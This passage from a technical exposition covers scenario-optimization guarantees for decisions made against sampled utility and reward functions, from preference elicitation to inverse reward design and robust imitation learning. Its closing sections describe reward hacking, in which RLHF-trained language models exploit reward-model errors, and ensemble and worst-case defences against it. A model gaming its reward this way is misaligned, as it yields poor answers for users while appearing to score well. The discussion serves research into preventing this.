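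Hu and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1. On this scale, a floor of t̂ = 0.6 means that all but a share ε of the functions rank the decision at least as high as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. For linear weights, scaling every attribute from 0 to 1 and making the weights sum to 1 is enough.

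The convention works less well if the functions disagree about which outcomes are best and worst. In the example with θ, x = 1 is the best choice when θ is 0.5 and the worst when θ is 10. One could rescale each function to run from 0 at its own worst choice to 1 at its own best. The full worst case then gives x = 0.41, up from 0.01, and a floor of 0.64. The functions with θ = 0 and θ = 10 now set the floor. On the original scale, the utility at x = 0.41 is −2.8 if θ is 10, so the strong aversion counts for much less on the new scale.

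Both scales fit the person's choices equally well, so the analyst has to choose between them by judgement before solving the program. The rule must also scale each function separately. If it used the highest and lowest values across the whole sample, each constraint would depend on the other draws, and the theorem would no longer apply.

### Minimizing the largest regret

Regret is the difference between the best utility a person could have had and the utility they get. To minimize the largest regret, first find b_i, the highest value that u_i reaches over all permitted decisions. This takes one optimization for each draw. Then solve

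minimize r subject to b_i − u_i(x) ≤ r for i = 1, …, N.

The program is still convex and has the same number of variables, so the same N is enough. The guarantee is now that the decision's regret exceeds r for at most a share ε of the elicited set. Adding a constant to a utility function no longer matters, because it changes b_i and u_i(x) equally. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number still scales its regret, so the analyst has to choose the units.

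In the example with θ on its original scale, minimizing the largest regret over the full range of θ gives x = 0.19. The largest regret is then 1.13, reached at both θ = 0 and θ = 10. The floor-based choice, x = 0.01, has a regret of 1.8 at θ = 0. Minimizing regret gives a less extreme decision because regret also counts the benefit lost by doing too little.

Minimizing the largest regret does not help if the sample misses the upper range. In that case x = 1 is best under every sampled function, so the program reports a largest regret of zero. If the true θ is in the upper range, the regret is between 7.1 and 8.1. The guarantee from 50 draws is also weaker. The lowest and highest θ in the sample can now determine the decision together, so the binomial sum needs d = 2. The confidence that at most 5% of the set exceeds the stated regret is then 72% instead of 92%.

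The choice between a floor on utility and a limit on regret also affects which questions to ask. In simulations, Vayanos and colleagues found that the best questions changed when they switched from worst-case utility to worst-case regret. The analyst should therefore choose the criterion before questioning the person.

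## Where the probabilities over utility functions come from

The scenario theorem holds for any distribution P over the elicited set, so it can't be used to choose one. An analyst could get a thousand utility functions by interviewing a thousand people, by drawing from a distribution fitted to one person's answers, or by running hit-and-run sampling on the elicited set. The program and the required N would be the same each time, but ε would bound the probability of violation under a different distribution.

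### A share of people

If the draws are people picked at random from a population, ε is the share of that population whose utility falls below the floor. One can check this by interviewing more people.

Such draws take a lot of work to collect. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013) uses a study of women at a San Francisco clinic who were deciding whether to have prenatal tests, which detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage. Each woman had to assess 22 outcomes, and only 51 of the 70 finished the interview. Suppose the clinic has already settled on a recommendation and only wants a lower bound on its utility. If it uses the lowest of the 51 women's utilities, it can be 93% confident that at most 5% of the population has a lower one. The population here is women who attend such a clinic and would finish such an interview.

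The interviewers also measured every utility in two ways. They asked each woman what gamble she would accept in place of an outcome, and they asked her to rate the outcome on a scale. The two methods gave such different numbers that Chajewska and Koller treated the results as two separate databases. The share of women below a floor therefore depends partly on which method is used.

Chajewska and Koller fitted a mixture of normal distributions to each database. A computer can draw a thousand utility functions from such a fit, but they contain no more information about the population than the 51 interviews did. A scenario guarantee based on these draws would cover only the fitted distribution, just as the flight controller's guarantee covered only its stored errors.

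In both databases, the best-fitting model had three groups of women, whose utilities depended on the attributes in different ways. When one policy has to serve everybody, a violation level of 5% allows it to fail every member of a group that makes up 4% of the population. An analyst who finds this unacceptable can sample each group separately and set a violation level for each.

### A degree of belief

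A patient choosing a test wants to know about her own utility rather than the share of women who would regret the choice, so Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, use a distribution that represents "our beliefs about that patient's utility function". They start from the population's distribution, ask the patient to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and remove the part of the distribution that her answer rules out. They ask whichever question they expect to improve the decision most, and stop when the expected loss from the best current recommendation falls below a threshold.

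They tested the method on the same 51 women, each time fitting the distribution without a fifth of them. With the looser of two thresholds, the method used between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the assumed age of the mother. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest was 0.28. With the stricter threshold, it used between 5.9 and 9.0 questions, and the largest loss fell to 0.087.

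If the thousand functions come from such a distribution, ε is the probability, given the prior and the answers, that this patient's utility falls below the floor. The confidence 1 − β concerns only the computer's random draws, and the analyst can bring it as close to 1 as they like by drawing more. More draws cannot correct a prior that does not suit the patient. For example, Chajewska and colleagues mention that a woman who knows a child with Down's syndrome is more likely to rate having such a child as less desirable. If the prior ignores this, the stated ε may be wrong for her.

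Someone who has a distribution of beliefs can maximize expected utility instead of a floor, as Chajewska and colleagues do, which takes the size of a loss into account. In the earlier example, with utility 2√x − θx, 1% of the distribution had θ between 9 and 10. The mean of θ was 0.59, so expected utility is highest at x = 1. If that 1% had θ = 1,000 instead, the mean would be 10.5 and the best x would be 0.009. The sampled program with 50 draws would still choose x = 1 in the 60% of samples that miss the rare values.

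### A share of volume

Uniform sampling from the elicited set requires no database and no explicit prior. Here ε is a share of the set's volume, which depends on how the analyst describes the set.

Suppose the person's answers show only that θ lies between 0.01 and 10. Since θ is a rate of exchange between the activity and its benefit, the analyst could just as well describe the same utility functions by 1/θ, or by the logarithm of θ. The worst case is θ = 10 in every description. But the probability that θ exceeds 5 varies enormously:

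| Uniform quantity | θ between 0.01 and 10 | θ between 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ln θ | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1/θ | 0.001 | 0.40 |

The choice of description can greatly change the decision. Suppose the analyst takes a very large sample from the wider range and drops the 20% of draws with the highest θ. If θ is uniform, the highest remaining value is about 8, which gives x = 0.016. If ln θ is uniform, it is about 2.5, which gives x = 0.16, ten times as much of the activity. The analyst would report a violation level of about 20% in both cases. But 75% of the values between 0.01 and 10 are above 2.5, so the second decision would have a violation level of about 75% if θ were uniform.

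Lists of weights have the same problem. The housing policy that scored 1 on eight attributes and 0 on the ninth rated below one half in 0.4% of the set. If the agency splits the ninth attribute into two and the policy scores 0 on both, that share rises to 2%, even if neither the policy nor the agency's preferences have changed.

Uniform sampling also implies a choice of prior. If the answers contain no errors, updating a prior on them rules out every utility function outside the elicited set and leaves the relative probabilities of those inside unchanged. A uniform draw from the elicited set is therefore a draw from the posterior of someone whose prior was uniform over the particular parameters used to describe the utility functions.

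Asking more questions reduces the difficulty. Once the answers narrow θ to between 4 and 6, the three descriptions give probabilities between 0.40 and 0.50.

### The case for keeping the worst case

A person's stated preferences determine a set of possible utility functions, but don't make any function in the set more likely than another. In *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build such a set from pairwise choices and optimize for its worst case. They assume that one function is the true one, so a probability could at least describe how likely a given function is to be the true one.

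Some people may have no single true utility function. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok drop the assumption that a person can rank every pair of lotteries. They keep the other standard axioms and show that a set of utility functions represents the person's preferences. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set does. If two functions in the set rank a pair of lotteries in opposite orders, the person does not rank that pair. It makes no sense to ask how likely each function is to be the person's real one, because the whole set represents their preferences.

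This representation can also include redundant functions, which change ε. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together represent someone's preferences. Adding their average, (u₁ + u₂)/2, doesn't change those preferences, because whenever u₁ and u₂ agree on a ranking, so does the average. But if only u₂ puts a decision below the floor, adding the average can reduce the share of functions for which the decision fails from half to a third. The worst case stays the same, because the average can't be lower than the lower of the two.

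*Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni, 2002) gives conditions under which a person ranks lotteries by their lowest expected utility across a set of utility functions. The interpretation is that a cautious person is unsure how to evaluate the outcomes and goes by the worst evaluation. If the analyst is using this person's own set, a floor that ignores 5% of the functions misrepresents what they want.

Together these results give a strong reason not to treat ε as the probability of a mistake, but a weaker reason to maximize the worst case. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues describes when a person has a preference, but not how to choose when they have none. Maximizing the lowest utility is an additional rule, which someone with incomplete preferences could reject. Maccheroni's theorem does lead to that rule, but only for people whose choices meet its conditions. One of these is that a random mixture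 of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two. Maximizing the worst case also requires a common scale for the utility functions, which preferences do not provide, so the analyst still has to make judgements.

### Weights that express importance

Campi and Garatti allow P to describe the relative importance of different values of an uncertain parameter, and a measure over utility functions can likewise describe importance rather than probability. An analyst can accept that no function is the true one and still think that those at the edge of the set should have less influence. The violation level ε is then the share of total importance assigned to functions under which the decision falls below the floor.

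Under this reading, the analyst can raise the importance of a range of θ because a mistake there would be serious, though that would be a bad reason to raise its probability. Suppose the range with θ between 9 and 10 has a probability of 1%, but the analyst gives it an importance of 10%. Fifty draws then miss the range only 0.5% of the time instead of 60%, and a decision that fails throughout it has a violation level of at least 10%, so it can't meet a limit of 5%. If 1% was the right probability, the change weakens the guarantee only slightly. No value of θ is more than 1.1 times as probable as it is important, so a limit of 5% on importance implies a limit of 5.5% on probability.

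The drawback is that ε is no longer a prediction. A second survey can show that ε was wrong if it is a share of people, but no observation can show that a decision neglects more than 5% of the importance, because the analyst assigned the importance. A new scenario is only another computer-generated number, and 1 − β is only the confidence that the computer's sample was representative. Two people who disagree about the weights will also disagree about ε, and they cannot use the theorem to determine who is right.

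The analyst can at least avoid relying on a single set of weights. For the range from 0.01 to 10, the analyst could choose at random for each draw whether θ, ln θ or 1/θ is uniform. The violation level under any one of these distributions is at most three times the level under the resulting mixture. Because only the highest θ drawn determines the floor, 412 draws guarantee a violation level of at most 5% under all three distributions with β = 0.001, compared with 135 draws for a single distribution.

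### Answers that contradict each other

All of this assumes that the answers are reliable, but people often choose differently when asked the same question again. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that choices between gambles are consistent only about 75–85% of the time.

Suppose a person who is asked the same question twice gives the same answer 80% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely on every question, each answer has about an 89% chance of matching the person's true preference, and the chance that ten answers all match is 30%. An elicited set that assumes all ten are correct would therefore exclude the true function 70% of the time, and even a very small ε would give no assurance about that function.

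Chen and Liu assume that the person has one true utility function but adds a random error to each expected utility when choosing. With a common distribution for the errors, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing lottery A over lottery B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(E[u(A)] − E[u(B)])/σ)),

where σ measures the size of the errors. If A's expected utility is higher by 0.1 and σ is 0.05, the person chooses A 88% of the time. Chen and Liu look for the function u and the value of σ that make the observed answers most probable. They require u to be increasing and concave with a limited slope, and show that this gives a convex problem. Under some conditions on the questions, the estimate approaches the true function as the number of answers grows.

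The result is a single function, so there is no distribution to sample from. Combining the formula with a prior would provide one, and a function that conflicts with an answer would become less probable instead of being ruled out. Chen and Liu note that this calculation is difficult when the utility function can have any shape, and most work of this kind covers only a finite number of outcomes.

A person's choices can vary because of response errors, which can come from inattention or a passing mood, or because their tastes change with their circumstances. Suppose someone chooses A over B six times out of ten. If the other four choices were errors, A is the better option for this person, and enough further answers will remove the doubt. If the person's tastes vary, more answers will only confirm the 60:40 split. In that case, the scenario program can draw from the person's changing utility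 functions, and ε is the share of occasions on which the decision falls below the floor.

### Guarding against a set of distributions

*Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* assumes that a person's tastes vary, for instance with mood, and that nobody knows their exact distribution. In its example, Hannah can't decide between two jackets. Jacket A has a utility of 0.9 for her in one mood and 0.4 in another, while jacket B always has a utility of 0.5. If she says she prefers A one day and B another, no single utility function fits both answers, so the set of utility functions elicited in the ordinary way is empty.

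Let p be the probability of the mood in which she prefers A. If her past purchases show that p is at least 0.5, the average utility of A is at least 0.65, so the model recommends A. Without any information about p, the lowest possible average for A is 0.4, so the model recommends B, which is also the worst-case choice. A has the higher average whenever p is above 0.2, so the recommendation does not require a precise estimate of p.

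The same approach gives a range of answers in the example with 2√x − θx. Suppose the analyst does not know the probability that θ lies between 9 and 10 rather than between 0 and 1, but can put an upper limit on it. With a limit of 5%, the worst-case average utility is highest at x = 1. With a limit of 10%, the best x falls to 0.51, and with 20% to 0.19. With no limit, it is 0.011, close to the full worst-case answer. This approach is a compromise between trusting one distribution and ignoring probabilities, but it gives a guarantee only for the average utility, whereas the sampled program limits the share of moods in which the person is badly off.

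To construct the set of distributions from data, the model describes each observed utility function by a list of increments, which are the amounts by which utility rises between chosen levels of each attribute. The utility of a decision is linear in these increments, so only their average matters. A method called the bootstrap finds a range of plausible averages by resampling the observations:

1. Compute the average of the N observed lists and how much the lists vary.
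2. Draw N lists from the observed ones, with repetition allowed. Record how far their average is from the original one, relative to how much the new lists vary. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Keep the most central of these differences, for example 80% of them, and form the smallest convex set that contains them.
4. Convert this set back to the original units and use it to mark out the plausible averages around the observed one.

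The decision then maximizes the lowest utility over these averages. A more traditional method draws an ellipsoid around the observed average. In the paper's tests, the theoretical formula for the ellipsoid's size would have made it so large that the worst-case value was zero.

In simulations with three attributes and 20 observations, the bootstrap version achieved an average utility of 0.63, compared with 0.40 for a decision that maximized the sample average. With 200 observations, the figures were 0.67 and 0.58. These results are for the best-performing set size, around 80% confidence. Larger sets made the decisions too cautious. The best size could be identified because the true distribution was known in the simulations, but a user would have to choose a size without that knowledge.

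The paper also applies the method to a car manufacturer with $200 million to spend on ten possible projects. It estimates buyers' preferences from market shares in each of 24 months and treats the differences between months as changes in a single buyer's preferences. Two projects, a testing system and a shared platform for small cars, are in the best plan at every confidence level tested. The plan also includes a new car model at 70% confidence, an engine upgrade instead at 80%, and neither at 90%. The guaranteed average utility falls from 0.551 to 0.538 and then to 0.516.

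These confidence levels assume that the 24 months are independent draws from one distribution. But preferences in neighbouring months are likely to be similar. The data also come from 2013 and 2014, when petrol was expensive and fuel economy mattered more to buyers, so resampling them cannot show what buyers would want if petrol became cheap.

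## Learning agents that plan against sampled reward functions

A reward function scores everything an automated agent might do, and engineers build the agent to collect the highest total. The designer in effect writes a utility function by hand and may leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggested treating the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, much like an answer to a survey question.

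In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only lawns and dirt paths in mind, so her reward function doesn't account for lava. If the robot later encounters lava, a planner that optimizes her function as written may send it straight across.

The method considers many possible true reward functions, each a weighted sum of features such as the type of terrain. It assumes that Alice is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If w is the true list of weights and w̃ is the list she writes, then

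P(w̃ given w) ∝ exp(κ × the average true reward that w̃ leads to in training),

where κ measures how good she is at designing rewards. Combining this formula with a prior over w gives a posterior. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so Alice's function provides no evidence about lava, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior.

Computing the posterior exactly would require solving a planning problem for every function Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling some of those functions or by treating the behaviour that w̃ leads to as κ demonstrations by an expert. They then draw weights w₁, …, w_N and choose the path with the best worst case:

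maximize over paths the minimum of w_i · φ(path) over i = 1, …, N,

where φ(path) lists the path's total features.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed in training, but lava produced a reading like the target's on one and like grass's on the other. In both versions, the robot entered lava less often with this method than with a planner that optimized the reward exactly as written.

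Two harder versions had no lava indicator and described each cell with 50 numbers instead. The method still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. Both planners did worse when her reward depended on a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target, which misled the literal planner. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer the weights from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers.

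### Worst case per path or per step

The formula above uses one set of sampled weights for the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the minimum separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses one cell of type A and one of type B. One sampled function scores them −5 and +1, and another scores them +1 and −5. The path totals −4 under either function, but adding the minimums from each step gives −10.

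The more cautious version, which takes the minimum reward at each step, worked substantially better in their preliminary tests. They suspect this is because they had only a limited sample from an approximate posterior. Taking the minimum over the whole path requires a single sampled function that gives low reward to every dangerous terrain, whereas taking it at each step requires only that each dangerous terrain get low reward from at least one sampled function.

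As with sampled utility functions, both versions need a common reference point, because adding a constant to a feature everywhere changes the reward under each w_i by a different amount. If the features are shifted so that one of two actions has all zeros, the planner chooses that action unless the other is better under every sampled function. The experiments compared three reference points: the starting position, the average features of the training behaviour, and a measure of the total reward available on the map. The training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps usually had a similar route.

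### When the sampled plan has a guarantee

The path-wide version has the form of a scenario program, in which each sampled reward function sets one constraint on the floor t. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give no bound on the violation probability, but the 2008 theorem provides one if the planner may choose among randomized policies, which assign a probability to each action in each state.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a standard description of policies that makes the problem convex. Let v(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by a factor γ per step. The numbers v(s, a) must be nonnegative and satisfy

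the sum over a of v(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ × the sum over s′ and a of P(s given s′, a) v(s′, a)

for every state s, where p₀ is the distribution of the starting state. These constraints are linear, so the permitted values of v form a convex set. The policy's expected feature totals, μ, are linear in v, so they form a convex set too. The expected reward is w · μ, which leaves the program

maximize t subject to w_i · μ ≥ t for i = 1, …, N.

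This is the earlier program for weighted attributes, with the k features as the attributes, so d = k + 1. If the w_i are independent draws from the posterior and the solution is unique, then with confidence 1 − β, the policy has probability at most ε of scoring below t̂ under a newly drawn reward function. The guarantee still holds when the reward of the training behaviour is subtracted, because the amount subtracted under w_i depends only on w_i.

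For four terrain indicators, ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁵, the binomial sum requires 405 draws. For 50 features it requires about 1,730. The size of the map affects how long the program takes to solve, but not the number of draws required. If the robot must commit to a single path, the set of choices is no longer convex, but the bound for finite lists still applies. A grid has at most 4²⁰ (about a trillion) paths of 20 moves, and 765 draws are enough for the guarantee to hold for all of them.

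The version that takes the minimum at each step uses its sample to set a minimum score for each of the four terrains. As in Gallo and colleagues' problems with uncertain limits, the binomial sum with d = 4 bounds the probability that a new reward function scores any terrain below its minimum, and 366 draws are enough. If no terrain scores below its minimum, every path earns at least its planned total, so the bound holds even if the planner misses the best path. If every cell has different features, though, d becomes the number of cells.

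### Approximate posteriors and neural policies

Most algorithms that sample reward functions produce a chain of correlated draws, as the hit-and-run sampler does, so an analyst has to keep only widely spaced ones. An approximate posterior is harder to correct for, because the theorem then applies to the distribution the algorithm actually samples, and neither ε nor β measures how far that distribution is from the intended posterior.

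Larger problems usually require a neural network to represent the policy. The expected reward is not concave in the network's parameters, so training may stop at a poor local optimum. Training also only estimates each policy's reward from trial runs. The theorems for non-convex problems could still apply if training were reproducible and the final policy met every sampled constraint, but finding a support list would require retraining the network without each reward function in turn.

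A simpler way to get a guarantee is to test the finished policy on fresh reward functions, much as Schnitzer and colleagues tested a drone's policy in fresh wind conditions. With 99.9% confidence, the lowest expected reward over 135 independent draws from the posterior is a lower bound on the policy's expected reward for at least 95% of the posterior. If the rewards are linear in known features, it is enough to estimate μ once and multiply it by each of the 135 sampled w_i. Error in the estimate of μ must be accounted for separately.

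### Quantiles and tail averages

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, use this shortcut to evaluate policies for Atari video games. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, starts with 12 recorded games and judgements about which recording in each pair is better. A neural network turns each screen into 65 features, and the method samples feature weights that fit the judgements, allowing for mistakes in them. For each policy, it then reports the average predicted reward and the 5% quantile, the value below which 5% of the sampled functions' predictions fall.

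The table shows their results for the game Breakout. They trained policies A and D on the real score and stopped both early, A much earlier than D. They trained the next policy in the table on the average of the sampled reward functions. The idle policy never releases the ball.

| Policy | Average predicted reward | 5% quantile | Real average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| D | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
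| Trained on average reward | 88.1 | 25.2 | 392.5 |
| Idle | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0.0 |

The idle policy has by far the highest average because the game runs for nearly 100,000 steps and many of the sampled functions give a small reward for every step. Others give a small penalty, which also adds up, so the policy correctly ranks last by the quantile. In some other games, the sampled functions ranked policies less accurately. Brown and Niekum suspect that the network's features fitted the 12 recordings too closely.

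The method generates 100,000 draws in about five minutes on a laptop. An older method that solved the game again for each draw would take more than ten hours for a single draw. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) trained the features on additional tasks, such as predicting the next state, and drew 200,000 samples. Policies trained on the results beat the best recording in all five games tested. If 100,000 draws were independent, the share of the posterior below the reported 5% quantile would very probably be within about 0.2 percentage points of 5%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the draws come from a chain.

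Optimizing a policy for its quantile is NP-hard, and the quantile ignores how bad the worst 5% are. Brown and colleagues therefore maximize

λ × the average reward + (1 − λ) × the average over the worst tail,

where the tail average is the expected shortfall from the water network example, now applied to rewards. With λ = 1 the policy ignores risk, and with λ = 0 only the tail counts. They object to a pure worst case because it can make an agent avoid anything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede the same point, noting that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

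One test involves a machine that ages in four stages. At each stage the operator can replace parts, at an uncertain cost, or do nothing and risk damage that may cost far more. The tail was the worst 1% of 2,000 sampled reward functions, or 20 functions. With λ = 1, the best policy never replaces parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaces them at the second and third stages and always does at the fourth. Values of λ between these extremes improved the tail considerably with only a small loss in average reward.

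Their program for λ = 0 turns out to have the same form as the scenario programs that pay a penalty for violations:

maximize t − (ξ₁ + … + ξ_N)/20 subject to w_i · μ ≥ t − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

Garatti and Campi's theorem therefore gives a guarantee that Brown and colleagues do not state. The policy has four free probabilities, one for each stage, so adding t makes five variables. At most 20 sampled functions fall below t and at most five lie exactly on it, which limits the complexity to 25. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, the theorem guarantees with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that a new reward function gives the policy less than t with probability at most 3.2%. Basing the floor on the lowest of the 2,000 would reduce this limit to about 1.2%, but the floor would also be lower. For λ above zero the argument fails, because every draw affects the average and so can affect the policy.

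In a second test, a single demonstration showed a route across white cells and gave little information about red ones. A method that guards against the worst possible reward avoided red cells but also tried to match the demonstration's features, so it moved erratically and did not always finish quickly. The tail-average policies did better on average and in the tail. All these comparisons judge policies by the sampled posterior, so they do not show how the policies would perform if that posterior were wrong.

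Javed, Brown and colleagues extended the objective to neural policies in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021). After each batch of trial runs, their algorithm scores the runs under every sampled reward function and gives the functions in the tail extra weight in the next update. In one test, they taught a simulated robot to collect rubbish and stay out of a border region, using only three comparisons between demonstrations. With λ = 0.8, the best value they tried, the robot collected 8.4 pieces per run and spent 0.1 steps in the border region. A policy trained on the average sampled reward collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps in the region.

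Putting all the weight on the tail (λ = 0) made training unstable. In a navigation task, the resulting policy did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2, both on average and in the tail. An exact optimizer would have done at least as well in the tail with λ = 0 as with λ = 0.2, so the result illustrates why the guarantees for convex problems do not carry over to neural policies.

### Sampling states and actions

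In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) apply the scenario approach directly to learning from an expert. They look for one cost function that explains the expert's behaviour, using pairs of a state x and an action a as scenarios rather than sampled reward functions.

A cost function c explains the behaviour if there is a function u, the lowest achievable long-run cost from each state, that meets two requirements. The first is that

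c(x, a) − u(x) + γ × the expected u at the next state ≥ 0

for every x and a, so that no action beats u. The second is that the left-hand side averages zero along the expert's own path. States and actions are continuous, so the first requirement is an infinite set of constraints. Kamoutsi and colleagues write c and u as weighted sums of n_c and n_u known functions, draw N pairs (x, a), and minimize the slack needed to satisfy both requirements. A further constraint rules out constant costs, which would explain any behaviour.

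The scenario theorem limits the share of pairs at which the first requirement fails, but they want to limit the size of the failure everywhere. As in the earlier argument about distance from the worst-case optimum, a failure larger than h at one pair implies failures at all nearby pairs, here within a ball of radius h/L, where L is the most the left-hand side can change per unit of distance. Let g(r) be a lower bound on the probability that a sampled pair falls in any given ball of radius r. It is then enough to choose N for

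d = n_c + n_u + 1 and ε = g(h/L).

The formula includes one more term of the binomial sum than the 2008 theorem requires. With confidence 1 − β, no constraint fails by more than h beyond the slack already allowed.

The number of samples grows quickly with dimension, because g(r) shrinks like r^m when a state and action together have m coordinates. Halving h multiplies N by about four if m = 2 and by about 1,000 if m = 10. Kamoutsi and colleagues think the method suits small and medium-sized problems, and suggest that drawing state-action pairs from those the expert visits might help. The guarantee also weakens when h is translated into performance. Under the inferred cost, the expert's performance differs from optimal by at most (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) times the total slack, and this factor is 101 for the γ of 0.99 in their experiment.

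That experiment has one state variable, one action variable and 13 decision variables. Over 1,000 runs, far fewer samples than the theorem requires were enough. Even so, a small violation level would mean only that the inferred cost function satisfies the inequality for most pairs. Many other cost functions may explain the same expert's behavior, and the bound does not limit how many of them would assign a high cost to a new plan.

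### Ensembles in training from human feedback

Since 2017 the same problem has become important for language models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model to the choices, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. They also penalise it for moving too far from the original model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this can fail even when the reward model fits the comparisons well, because training favours answers that the reward model overrates. Errors that are small on average can therefore lead to a large loss. The language model can then produce repetitive or wordy answers that people judge to be poor.

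A common precaution is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three popular rules are special or limiting cases of one formula. If r₁, …, r_K are the scores that the K models give an answer, the formula replaces them with

−b × ln of the average of exp(−r_i/b).

The formula comes from letting an adversary choose how much weight each model gets, with a penalty, scaled by b, for moving away from equal weights. As b grows, the formula's value approaches the mean of the scores, and as b falls to zero, it approaches the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus variance/(2b), which is the third rule.

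Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. With b = 1, the exact formula gives 0.18 and the variance rule gives 0.24. With b = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives about −3, far below every model's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at 71% with five models. They still recommend the variance rule as the default, because small ensembles provide even less information about the rest of the distribution.

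Giving each answer the lowest score from any sampled model resembles the per-step version of inverse reward design, but the samples are much smaller, usually three to ten models. Even for an answer chosen in advance, ten independent draws give only 89% confidence that at most 20% of such models would score it below the sample minimum, and five draws give 67%. This calculation does not cover training, which searches a huge range of answers for ones that all the sampled models score highly.

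Worst-case scoring has had mixed results in experiments. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that it has reduced reward hacking, especially when the human labels were noisy. But Hahami and colleagues cite experiments in which the minimum did worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. All of the rules also depend on the models disagreeing most where they are least reliable, which ordinary training does not ensure.

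*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes the worst case over reward functions with a chosen correlation r to the one the designer supplied, rather than using an ensemble to represent the uncertainty. This set can include rewards unlike any that an ensemble would produce, but the user has to choose r. The paper tests the method in five environments, including traffic control and training from human feedback, and tries nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 in each. In the human feedback environment, it also compares the method with an ensemble.

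### Errors that every sampled reward shares

Inverse reward design avoided lava because the sampled functions scored it differently. If they had all given lava the same wrong score, the minimum over them would also have been wrong, however many functions the planner drew. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that this could happen, for example, if the only features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, because probably no weighted sum of them would match what Alice wants, so every draw would be wrong somewhere. Their model also assumes that a designer's mistakes are independent, but real designers may repeat the same kind of mistake.

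Reward models in an ensemble often share training data and an underlying language model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reviews experiments in which ensembles were more robust when their members had differed since the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Some failures still appeared in every member.

Adding more models can make a shared error more influential. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and each model's score is the true quality plus a shared error and an error of its own. The errors are all independent and normal with standard deviation 1. A single model's top-scoring answer is overrated by 4.6 on average, half of it from the shared error. Averaging ten models reduces this to 3.4, but the shared error's contribution rises from 2.3 to 3.1, because the individual errors mostly cancel out and the choice of answer then depends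 almost entirely on the shared one. Taking the minimum of the ten scores instead would lower each answer's score by about 1.5 on average, but the shared error would remain.

The scenario theorem remains true in such cases. If every function in P overrates a policy, the violation probability under P can be tiny, and fresh draws from P will confirm that it is. Only information from outside P can reveal this kind of error, such as people's direct judgments of the finished policy's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to correcting a misspecified reward.
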